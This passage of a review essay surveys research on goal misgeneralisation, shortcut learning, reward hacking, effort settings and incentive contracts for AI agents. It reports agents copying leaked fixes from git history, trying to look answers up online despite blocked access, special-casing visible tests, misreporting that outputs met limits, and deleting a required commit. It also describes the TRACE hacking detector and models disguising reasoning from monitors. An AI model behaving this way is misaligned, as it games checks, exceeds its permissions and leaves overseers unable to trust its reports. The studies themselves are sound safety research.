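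The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct throughout, because the agent earned it only by touching the coin. But in every training level, going right earned the same reward as going for the coin, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

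The term "goal misgeneralisation" covers only failures in which the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares how probable the agent's behaviour would be for agents pursuing some reward with how probable it would be for policies that pursue none. If the agent earns little reward but its behaviour is more probable for the goal-directed agents, it has misgeneralised. An agent that kept falling into obstacles would not count, because it would lack the ability to do the task.

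Average scores can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent running through a level will often hit the coin by accident, and the paper suggests that the small difference between the two agents may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely fixes the problem in this game. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Both remedies require someone to notice that the agent could learn to seek the coin's usual position instead of the coin. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow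 gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, and nothing in its training had indicated whether the goal was defined by colour or shape.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to avoid relying on a designer's foresight by selecting training levels with high regret. Regret is the best attainable reward minus the reward the agent gets. An agent that only runs right has high regret on levels that separate the coin from the right-hand wall, so training concentrates on those levels. The paper finds that this helps. Jueng's comparison also measured regret. In the grid, regret was about 2.4 when the pit reward was 5 but zero when it was 20, so regret cannot reveal that the reward itself is wrong.

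### Language models that learn a shortcut

The same ambiguity arises for a model that judges code. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even if every training label is right, a model may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the human engineer would say about it. The two policies differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a language-model counterpart of CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions in which the correct answer was always A. The reward was correct for all 1,266 training questions, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled.

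Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, where guessing would score 25%. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models remained highly accurate under the same training, but Mishra and colleagues found that size alone did not predict which models would take the shortcut.

Some models continued to work out the right number but chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of such answers was 66% according to a language-model judge but 19% according to a simple check of the final number in the reasoning, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how it is measured. The training schedule may also have encouraged this behavior. The models learned first to answer with only a letter, then to give the letter before the reasoning, and finally to reason first, so the habit of choosing A could have formed before the models produced any reasoning.

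The habit also spread to other subjects. On one prompt that offered a harmful option and an honest one, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was labelled A and in none when it was labelled B. After 200 further training steps with shuffled answers, some models recovered on mathematics, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on general-knowledge questions.

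Shortcuts can also affect how an agent uses tools, and checking the final answer may not reveal them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need Python. They attached an irrelevant label, such as one resembling a web index entry, to the factual questions. When they later attached that label to school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% without the label. The agent was rewarded for correct answers and not penalized for useless searches.

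Adding labels that suggested programming to the mathematics problems in training had no comparable effect. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence. The agent improved steadily on factual questions, from about 45% to 75%, but hardly at all on mathematics, so it never learned a strong habit of using Python that a label could trigger. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of one tool the agent learned to use well with one it did not, and the two differ in many other ways. If the explanation holds more widely, better agents will be more prone to this kind of shortcut, at least while they are learning.

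Deducting 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary removed the effect without lowering accuracy.

### Directed failures and incoherent ones

All of these explanations treat the failure as systematic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask how much of it is systematic. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, whereas a "hot mess" fails differently from one attempt to the next and serves no particular goal.

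They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much individual attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For coding tasks, each unit test counts as 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. If the agent passes a test with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence for that test is p. An agent that always passes the first of two tests and never the second has an error-incoherence of 0, while an agent that passes each test half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5, even though both fail half of the tests on average.

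Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, coding and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This pattern persisted when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy, so the fact that harder questions take longer does not fully explain it. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest.

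Averaging the answers from E attempts reduced the variance in proportion to 1/E but left the bias unchanged. Averaging helps with questions that have a fixed set of answers, but an agent that has already written wrong dates into a firm's accounts cannot average that action with 31 others.

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone repeats a task:

| Explanation | Repeated attempts | What should help |
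|---|---|---|
| A bad reward, well optimised | Same failure, with a high score | Changing the reward |
| Too little exploration | Same failure, scoring below what is attainable | Exploring more widely in training |
| A wrongly learned goal | Same failure wherever the goal and the objective differ | Training cases that separate the two |
| Incoherence | Different failures, especially on long tasks | Averaging, retrying or correcting errors |

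Qwen2.5-1.5B in Mishra and colleagues' study fits the third row. It chose A so consistently that nearly all of its error on questions with a different answer must be bias. This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, who chose tasks with clear targets and believe the training objectives for those tasks were not meaningfully wrong. They expect bias from a badly specified objective to come to dominate as models become more capable and other errors shrink. Their results are therefore a reason to worry relatively more about faulty rewards and less about models that pursue a goal nobody trained them on. The models they tested date from 2025, and stronger ones may behave differently on long tasks.

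In the invoice case, the firm could assign the agent the same repair 30 times. If the agent never opened the export module, incoherence would be a poor explanation. If it opened the module in half of the attempts, the result would be harder to interpret, because failures that occur in only some attempts are not necessarily aimless. For example, suppose an agent writes special cases for the visible tests in 28% of its attempts and fails a held-out test only in those attempts. Its error-incoherence on that test is 0.72, even though every failure came from gaming the tests.

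## Experiments that vary or measure a model's effort

The firm could also repeat the invoice repair at different effort settings, but most customers run a job only once, so they never learn what another setting would have done. Economists call such a service a credence good, because buyers cannot tell how much of it they needed even after they see the result. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* applies the term to reasoning effort and compares results across effort settings.

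### What a higher setting buys

The study tested eight models at several effort settings on four benchmarks. In two of them, the model gives a single answer to each question. One has 30 competition mathematics problems, and the other has 198 graduate-level science questions. In the other two benchmarks, the model works as an agent. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks. SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing real software projects, and the researchers used 44 of its tasks. They ran each agent task once per setting.

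Success usually rose with effort. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna solved 49% of tasks at low effort and 71% at extra high. But models sometimes failed tasks at a higher setting that they had solved at a lower one. GPT-5.6-sol gained five tasks and lost eight when it moved from high to extra high. All eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between their lowest and highest settings.

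Failing a task at a higher effort setting that was solved at a lower one is weak evidence that the extra effort did harm. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task at either setting will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore analysed another set of 113 programming tasks with four runs per setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Losses still occurred, but at rates comparable to chance. A customer who pays for one run at a high setting cannot count on it to solve what a cheaper run would have solved, though this may be due to chance.

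### Effort that goes into finding the answer

A more serious complication for the SWE-Bench Pro results is that the project copies given to the agents contained later version history, sometimes including the accepted fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high effort. On one task, with reasoning switched off, it repaired the code itself in 15 calls for $0.19. At extra high effort it did the same work, then found the accepted fix, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two matched byte for byte. That run took 27 calls and cost $1.00. Both runs passed.

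The researchers then removed the history, restricted internet access and reran the tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved at its lowest setting with reasoning on and at its highest tested setting.

| Model | With history, lowest | With history, highest | Without history, lowest | Without history, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6 | 84.1 | 47.7 | 56.8 |
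| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4 | 77.3 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 56.8 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9 | 70.5 | 54.5 | 43.2 |
| Inkling | 18.2 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9 | 93.2 | 54.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1 | 84.1 | 54.5 | 72.7 |

With the project history available, models solved on average 26 percentage points more of the tasks at their highest effort setting than at their lowest, compared with 8 points more without it. Some of this difference may reflect legitimate use, since programmers also consult project history and web pages. With 44 tasks, a change of a few points in one model means little. But all eight models did worse at their highest setting without the history, so it seems likely that much of the apparent benefit of effort came from reward hacking. Even with access blocked, GPT-5.6-sol tried to look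 up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at extra high effort, compared with 9.1% at low.

Higher effort also led to more checking. The researchers had a language model label the steps in a sample of runs. On SWE-Bench Pro without the history, all eight models checked their work more at the higher setting, whether they passed the tasks at both settings or failed them at both. Claude Sonnet 5's checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per run on Terminal-Bench tasks it passed at both settings. These comparisons leave out every task whose outcome changed, so they show that checking can be redundant but not how often it helps.

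An agent can also check the wrong thing. In one task, GPT-5.6-sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's verifier found that it did not. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. Its highest-effort run did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history, deleting a commit it had to preserve. In the invoice case, an agent on a high setting might run the date tests ten times and never try an export.

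### Paying for effort only after a failure

On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The number of calls roughly doubled, and the model reprocessed the growing record of the job with each call. Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money. GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort on the tasks it always solved, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

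Models could not reliably choose a suitable effort setting from the task description. A simple rule worked better. It starts at the lowest setting and retries at the highest only if the first attempt fails an outside check. Compared with always using the extra-high setting, the rule raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%.

Part of that advantage comes from having a second attempt. On the 113 programming tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.6% with up to two low-effort attempts (average cost $1.69), 76.8% with a low-effort attempt and then one at extra high ($3.80), and 79.9% with two at extra high ($6.04).

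The rule also needs a reliable check. The researchers used the benchmark's own grading, which a customer does not have. The firm with the invoice program would see its visible tests pass after the first cheap attempt, so it would never pay for the second.

### How early a model secures its reward

A model can copy an answer and then write a page of plausible working, so its effort setting does not show how much of the reasoning contributed to the answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called TRACE for detecting such cases. TRACE is based on the assumption that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that cheats should be able to earn its reward early in its reasoning.

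One set of experiments used small models trained on mathematics and programming tasks with loopholes. In one version, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. The goal of one puzzle was to find the most carrots a horse could earn on a chessboard. A trained model calculated a net gain of 2 carrots but then gave the maximum as 0, the number printed before the question.

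The procedure for a finished response is as follows:

1. Cut the written reasoning off at several percentages of its length.
2. At each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
3. Estimate the average reward at each cut. In mathematics, this means sampling five answers. In programming, it usually means writing one program and recording the share of tests it passes.
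4. Plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

Suppose the cuts are at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that works out the problem might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, which gives an area of 0.325 if straight lines join the points. A model that copies the answer might earn 0.8 at the first cut and 1 at the rest, which gives an area of 0.975. Wang and colleagues classify a response as hacking if its area is larger than the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

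They determined which responses depended on a loophole by giving the model a wrong hint or by regrading its answer without the loophole. They then compared TRACE with monitors, which were larger language models that read the reasoning and looked for cheating. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. Reasoning length did not help detect cheating, because it changed in much the same way in honest and cheating models.

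The monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. A current model might notice more in the reasoning, but it could not find evidence that isn't there. When the grader accepted negative numbers, for example, some models did ordinary-looking work and then put a minus sign in front of the result.

Wang and colleagues also report that TRACE can help find unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two groups by area and asked a language model to compare them. The model identified the leaked problem numbers, but they had already told it in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The test therefore provides little evidence that the method would find a loophole nobody suspected.

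### Early answers that are not shortcuts

A model may know an answer early because the question is easy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) finds that forced answers to easier questions are accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while harder questions require more reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's immediate answer matched its usual one on 67% of questions. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem because a model can guess from the options. Overthinking also inflates the area, because a model that honestly reaches the answer halfway through and keeps writing will appear to have secured its reward early. Comparing the model before and after training on questions known to have no loophole would help correct for this, but Wang and colleagues left that to later work.

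TRACE can also miss cheating. The threshold will be too high if the model already exploited hints before reinforcement learning. A loophole may also take work to use, as GPT-5.6-sol's search for the official fix did. Wang and colleagues expect that if developers penalised large areas during training, models would learn to earn the reward only after the full reasoning. They did not test this, but they cite Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that models learn to disguise their reasoning when a monitor's verdict on it counts towards the reward.

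The method needs access to the reward, including any faults in it. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) removes this requirement by comparing early forced answers with the model's own final answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) similarly forces an answer after each reasoning step to track how the model's choice changes. However, comparing answers with each other can miss repeated use of the same loophole. If any negative number earns the reward, a model that answers −3 at one cut and −7 at the next exploits the loophole both times, but its answers do not agree.

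Neither version would catch the agent in the invoice case if it honestly worked out the date repair and stopped there. Its curve would look normal because it would earn its reward only after doing the work that the tests reward. The inspection of the export module would be missing from both the reasoning and the score.

### An agent that pays for its own tokens

Economic theory gives one account of when such an agent would stop. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson consider an agent that buys tokens and receives a share α of the value of the output. Quality rises with the number of tokens, x, towards a ceiling M:

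q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

The constant k sets how quickly quality approaches the ceiling. If each token lowers the agent's payoff by c, measured in the same units as quality, the agent chooses x to maximise αq(x) − cx.

1. The agent stops when the next token costs as much as it earns, so αMk·e^(−kx) = c.
2. Let τ = c/(Mk), which is called the activation threshold. If α is at or below τ, even the first token is not worth buying. Above τ, the agent buys ln(α/τ)/k tokens, and quality is M(1 − τ/α).
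3. The principal keeps (1 − α)·M(1 − τ/α). This is largest when α = √τ.

With τ = 0.04, the best share is 0.2 and quality reaches 80% of the ceiling. An agent that received the full value of its work would reach 96%. The table shows why the principal does not offer a larger share. All columns after the first are percentages, and the last two are percentages of M.

| Agent's share α | Tokens, relative to α = 1 | Quality, relative to ceiling | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff after token costs |
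|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 60 | 54 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 80 | 64 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 72 | 90 | 54 | 27 |
| 1 | 100 | 96 | 0 | 83 |

At a share of √τ, the agent uses exactly half as many tokens as it would at a share of 1, whatever the value of τ. Quality falls by much less than half because additional tokens have diminishing returns.

The shortfall in this model arises because the principal cannot use the fixed-fee arrangement from Holmstrom's model, which would bring quality to 96% of the ceiling. The cause is different in the linear bonus model, because nobody in this model dislikes risk.

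The agent also privately chooses which language model to use. A higher share α can make a stronger, more expensive model worthwhile, and the agent switches to it at a particular value of α. The principal may therefore have to pay more than √τ just to keep the agent from using the cheaper model.

### Fitting the curve to real models

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curve to six open-weight models on two sets of questions, MATH (mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). They added a minimum number of tokens below which accuracy is zero. The accuracy ceiling for Llama-3.2-1B was 50% on MATH and 22% on MMLU-Pro. For the larger Llama-3.2-3B, it was 82% on MATH and 40% on MMLU-Pro. All twelve fits had an R² of at least 0.983.

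The researchers let each model answer every question under one generous token limit, then counted how many correct answers had finished within each smaller budget. The curve fits well, but it describes when complete answers arrived, not quite how a model performs when it tries to be brief. A model that knew it had 300 tokens might organise its work differently.

They also chose the token prices, usually so that switching would occur. With their prices for the two Llama models on MATH, the theory predicts a switch at a share of 0.367. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trying choices and recording the payoffs, switched at 0.409. On MMLU-Pro, the predicted switch was at 0.589 and the observed one at 0.633. The fitted curves for MATH imply that the principal's best share would be about 0.23 if the agent always used the larger model. At that share, however, the agent would use the smaller model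 and get about 46% of questions right. Just above 0.367, it would use the larger model and get about 70% right, which leaves the principal better off despite the higher payment.

The bandit algorithm is built to maximise profit, so its behaviour confirms the calculation more than it tests how language models respond to contracts. Sreenivas and Larson tested this more directly in a small additional experiment. They put three larger language models in the agent's position, told them to maximise profit and showed them the results of recent rounds. All three chose the stronger model more often as their share rose, but bought fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

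### Payment per token

Most customers of AI companies pay for tokens instead of a share of the output's value, which creates the opposite problem. If a provider charges p per token and each token costs it c, its profit on a job of x tokens is (p − c)x, which grows with every token, however little that token adds. In the example with τ = 0.04, using twice the efficient number of tokens would raise quality from 96% to 99.8% of the ceiling and double the bill. A provider paid this way can also profit by quietly substituting a cheaper model.

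The provider may be able to charge for additional tokens without generating them. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, show that providers have an incentive to misreport the token count and that customers cannot prove they have done so. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) connects this to Holmstrom's moral hazard. In its example, a model produces the reply "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens, but the customer sees only the words and has to trust the provider's count. The paper proposes an audit by a trusted third party with access to the model's next-token probabilities.

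Artola Velasco and colleagues find that charging a fixed price per character would remove the provider's incentive to misreport tokens, but the provider would still earn more from a longer reply. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways in which a provider could secretly lengthen replies, and all five substantially increased the billable output while largely preserving its usefulness. The paper's audit relies on there being a limit to how much a reply can be lengthened. The customer adds a similar request for greater length, and if this has unusually little effect, the provider may have already lengthened the reply. These experiments show that such overcharging is possible, but not that any company does it.

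### Describing an incentive and supplying resources

These arguments about payment all concern someone who can keep the money. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested whether telling a language model about a reward improves its performance. The experiment had 60 short tasks with answers that a program could check, 15 each on scheduling, table calculations, questions about documents, and planning. Each task ran under four conditions, for 240 runs in total.

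Half of the runs used a neutral prompt, and the other half used a persuasive one that told the model its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. Separately, half of the runs used a small DeepSeek model with a limit of 1,200 thinking tokens and one attempt. In the other half, the system sent the more valuable tasks to a more expensive Kimi model with 3,000 thinking tokens, checked every answer, and allowed one retry with feedback.

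| Condition | Success on all tasks | Success on scheduling | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, small model | 90.0% | 60% | 0.82 |
| Persuasive prompt, small model | 86.7% | 53% | 0.88 |
| Neutral prompt, more resources | 100% | 100% | 3.96 |
| Persuasive prompt, more resources | 100% | 100% | 3.71 |

The persuasive prompt had no detectable effect (p = 0.62 with the small model), but the experiment had little chance of detecting an improvement. Under the neutral prompt, the small model failed only six tasks, all in scheduling. Even if the persuasive prompt had fixed five of these and caused no new failures, an exact paired test would have given p = 0.06. The result is evidence against a large, reliable benefit from this prompt, but a moderate one remains possible. Sreenivas and Larson's controllers did respond to payment terms in a prompt, but the controllers' instructions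 made profit the objective.

The evidence that additional resources helped is stronger. Success on scheduling rose from 60% to 100% with the neutral prompt, and the improvement over all 60 tasks had a p-value of 0.032. (Su's abstract gives 0.008, which is the p-value for the comparison with the persuasive prompt.) But the better-resourced condition combined a different model, more thinking tokens, an outside check and a retry. Any one of these could have produced most of the gain, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of effort.

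The improvement also multiplied costs by 4.8, assuming the large model's tokens were priced at four times the small one's, and the value delivered per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62. At that increase in cost, even perfect success gives better value per unit of cost only if the original success rate is below about 21%.

Su reports much larger benefits in a separate simulation, in which an agent works through 3,000 tasks under different contracts. A full scheme of verified bonuses, earned permissions, regular reviews and case-by-case allocation of resources raised the value delivered per unit of cost from 7.09 to 16.67. The share of claimed successes that were false fell from 33.3% to 11.5%. The simulation used no language model, and its agent chose its effort by maximising a formula that Su wrote, so the agent's response to incentives was an assumption.

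That formula also favoured the full scheme, because Su set its term for intrinsic motivation to 0.3 under that scheme and to zero under every other contract. This term alone would have led the simulated agent to choose an effort of 0.3, even with no bonus and no prospect of future work. The agent's average effort was 0.556 under the full scheme and close to zero under the others.

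## Experiments with teams of agents that share one reward

Suppose the firm splits the invoice repair between two agents. One fixes how the program reads dates, the other fixes the export, and both earn a reward only if the finished program works. Neither gains from a failure, but the firm sees only the joint result and cannot tell how hard each agent worked. Economists have shown that this is enough to reduce effort when people divide a payment between them. Learning agents can end up idle even when each receives the whole reward, but for a different reason.

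### Why dividing the proceeds weakens effort

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considered a group whose members each choose an effort that the others cannot observe. Member i chooses effort aᵢ, bears its whole cost vᵢ(aᵢ), and receives a payment sᵢ(x) that depends only on the team's output x. The members divide the whole output among themselves, so the payments must satisfy

s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x.

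The efficient efforts are those that maximize output minus total cost. Holmstrom proved that with two or more members, no sharing rule of this kind makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium, which is a set of efforts where no member can gain by changing only their own.

If two members equally share an output that is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs e²/2, the efficient effort is 1 each. But each member receives only half of any output they add, so each stops at 0.5, and the team's surplus is 0.75 instead of 1. With ten members, each supplies a tenth of the efficient effort, and the team gets 19% of the possible surplus.

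Unequal or more complicated shares would not solve the problem. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the theorem, gives a proof that works roughly as follows:

1. At the efficient point, a little more effort costs a member exactly what it adds to output. A member who slacks enough to lower output by a small amount ε therefore saves about ε.
2. To deter this, the member's pay must fall by at least about ε whenever output falls by ε.
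3. Output does not reveal who slacked, so everyone's pay must fall by that much, or about nε in total.
4. The team has only ε less to divide, so the payments cannot fall by nε unless n is 1.

In Holmstrom's model of a single agent, hidden effort did harm only when luck affected the outcome and the agent disliked risk, but the team theorem holds without either condition.

The free-rider problem has a solution if members don't have to divide everything they produce and an outsider can keep some of the output. In the two-person example, the outsider could pay each member 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. Full effort costs each member 0.5, so each gains 0.4 by working and loses the payment by slacking. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the principal, and as a reason why firms with outside owners may have an advantage over partnerships. However, it is also an equilibrium for nobody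 to work, because if one member does nothing, the other would have to bear a cost of 2 to reach the target alone, which is more than the 0.9 payment.

*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one randomly chosen member after a bad result. If members dislike risk enough, this threat can sustain efficient effort even though the team still divides all its output among them.

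A developer training a team of agents can give each agent the full reward instead of dividing it, because a reward is a number and can be copied. Both agents working on the invoice program can receive a reward of 1 for the same success. In the example, members who each received the whole output would each choose the efficient effort, so Holmstrom's theorem gives no reason to expect free riding in such a team.

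### Idle agents that receive the full reward

Teams trained on a shared reward can contain members that do almost nothing. Sunehag and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, called this the "lazy agent" problem and traced it to partial observability. In their example, two football players learn from the number of goals their team scores. Once one player shoots better than the other, the team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so training teaches that player to stop shooting. The weaker player saves no effort by stopping and receives the same reward as its teammate, but it stops practising before it can become useful.

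A shared reward can also mislead an agent that cannot see what its teammates did. If a teammate scores, training strengthens whatever the agent was doing at the time. To address this, Sunehag and colleagues proposed a network that learns to split the team's expected reward into a sum of individual parts, so that each agent can learn from its own part.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in language models that take turns. In the framework they studied, ReMA, a "meta-thinking" agent plans a solution to a mathematics problem and a "reasoning" agent carries it out. Both agents are the same network given different instructions, and they are rewarded only for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blank text or repeated the other agent's text.

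Zhang and colleagues measured idleness by blocking the model's attention to one agent's message and recording how much the prediction of the next message changed. A small change meant that the message had contributed little. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell towards zero, and accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. An instruction against trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% but did not restore the reasoning agent's earlier influence.

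Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each conversation's effect on the network by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a six-turn conversation both succeed, each turn of the shorter one gets three times the weight. Conversations with an idle agent tended to be shorter early in training, so their successes counted for more. Under the same formula, each turn of a short failure also gets more weight, which contradicts the paper's claim that shorter conversations are penalised less when they fail. The bias towards short conversations therefore applies to successes and should weaken when many attempts fail.

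Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division, gives agents credit for influencing later steps, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 52.0% for ReMA, 55.1% for a single trained agent and 58.4% for Dr. MAMR. On the four benchmarks used to test the parts separately, restoring the division lowered the score by about 5 points, and removing the credit for influence lowered it by about 6. Some of these benchmarks are small. On one with 30 problems, the difference between 13.3% and 20% is two problems. Influence is also an imperfect measure of useful work, since a confident mistake can change a partner's next step as much as a good idea does.

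### Estimating each agent's contribution

A more direct approach asks how much better the team can expect to do because of what one agent did. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, give each agent credit equal to

expected team reward after its action − expected team reward before its action.

Suppose the team has a 50% chance of success when the agent repairing the export begins, and reading a particular file raises this to 70%. The agent earns credit of 0.2 for reading the file, even if a teammate later ruins the attempt. Under a plain shared reward, the agent would earn nothing from the ruined attempt. It would earn more from successful attempts, so the signal is right on average, but the variance caused by teammates grows with the size of the team.

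Estimating the two expectations is the hard part. One recent method, C3, reruns the rest of the job after alternative actions and has to evaluate the reward again each time. COSAC fits a regression that predicts the team's reward from each agent's action. It then samples what the later agents would probably have done and uses the regression to score those continuations. Deshmukh and colleagues found that COSAC reduced training regret, the reward lost while the team is still learning. On Python programming, regret was 61% lower than with a reward that every agent shared equally. On science questions, it was 17% lower than with the best comparable alternative.

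The basic regression assumes that the agents' contributions are additive. This fits the invoice program poorly, because the program works only if both repairs are right. Deshmukh and colleagues show that adding terms for pairs of agents can capture such interactions. Even with better estimates of credit, agents get no reward for work that doesn't affect the team's score, such as inspecting an export that no test covers.

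Idle agents in these studies put in too little effort, and the team's reward does not reveal it. But neither the football player nor the reasoning agent bears a burden that its teammates do not share. The remedy also differs from Holmstrom's, because the developer needs to attribute rewards correctly and does not need to withhold them.

### A private price for helping someone else

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, restored the private cost in a text game. Each of two agents has a case with several options, each with a visible value, and one of the options is secretly unsafe. An agent cannot discover the unsafe option in its own case, but it can pay to discover the one in its partner's. The game has four stages:

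1. Each agent sees its own case.
2. It either answers a simple question for a local reward of 0.35 or gives that up and pays a query cost, normally 0.10, to learn its partner's unsafe option.
3. An agent that queried can post an anonymous warning.
4. Each agent picks an option, and the right choice is the most valuable safe one.

An agent also earns 0.15 if its own final choice is right and 0.50 if both are. If both agents query, warn each other and choose correctly, each ends with 0.55. If both answer the local question instead, each ends with 0.35. An agent that queries alone loses 0.10, while its partner gets 0.50. Both agents earn more when both help, but helping is the better choice for each only if it is at least 90% sure that the other will help too.

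To separate the incentive from this guesswork about partners, Malenfant also ran a version with a scripted partner. A query by the agent guaranteed that the team succeeded, and a local answer guaranteed that it failed. Team success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share α of it. Querying then gains the agent α and costs it the local reward plus the query cost k, so the two choices are worth the same to the agent when

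α = 0.35 + k.

With k at 0.10, the agent gains by querying if its share is above 0.45. Below that, querying still benefits the team, but the agent loses more than it gains, which is a small example of Holmstrom's problem. Malenfant varied the share and the cost over 3,015 decisions per model. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which three models queried close to the predicted point, and the average distance between that point and the share at which each model switched.

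| Model | Share 0.05 too low | Share at the predicted point | Share 0.05 above | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 68.9 | 100.0 | 0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.030 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 0.024 |

The errors are small, but they don't fully describe Opus's behavior. Across all decisions where querying lowered its private payoff, Opus queried 46.3% of the time, far more than the 14.8% just below the predicted point. It must therefore have queried more often in some cases where its private loss was larger, which an agent that only compared payoffs would not do.

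Anthropic's Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying would reduce its own reward. It understood the game, correctly answering every question about which choice earned more. In its visible explanations, it sometimes acknowledged that querying would reduce its reward and prioritised keeping its partner from an unsafe choice. Malenfant interprets this as a policy that puts safety first, which fits the weak effect of the incentives: moving from low shares to high ones raised Fable's querying by only 4.7 points. However, a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, and the behaviour did not carry over to the full game. There, Fable queried in only 5.6% of cases when the query cost was 0.15, and its team never succeeded at any query cost tested. One possible reason is that the partner was now free to choose, so a query no longer guaranteed anything.

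The experiment shows that some models can follow a stated private incentive very closely, and that others understand it but do something else. It is weaker evidence about hidden effort in trained systems. In the game, effort is a single labelled action that lowers the agent's payoff by a stated amount, whereas a coding agent deciding whether to open another file is given no such figure. The models were also told their payoffs in a prompt rather than trained on them.

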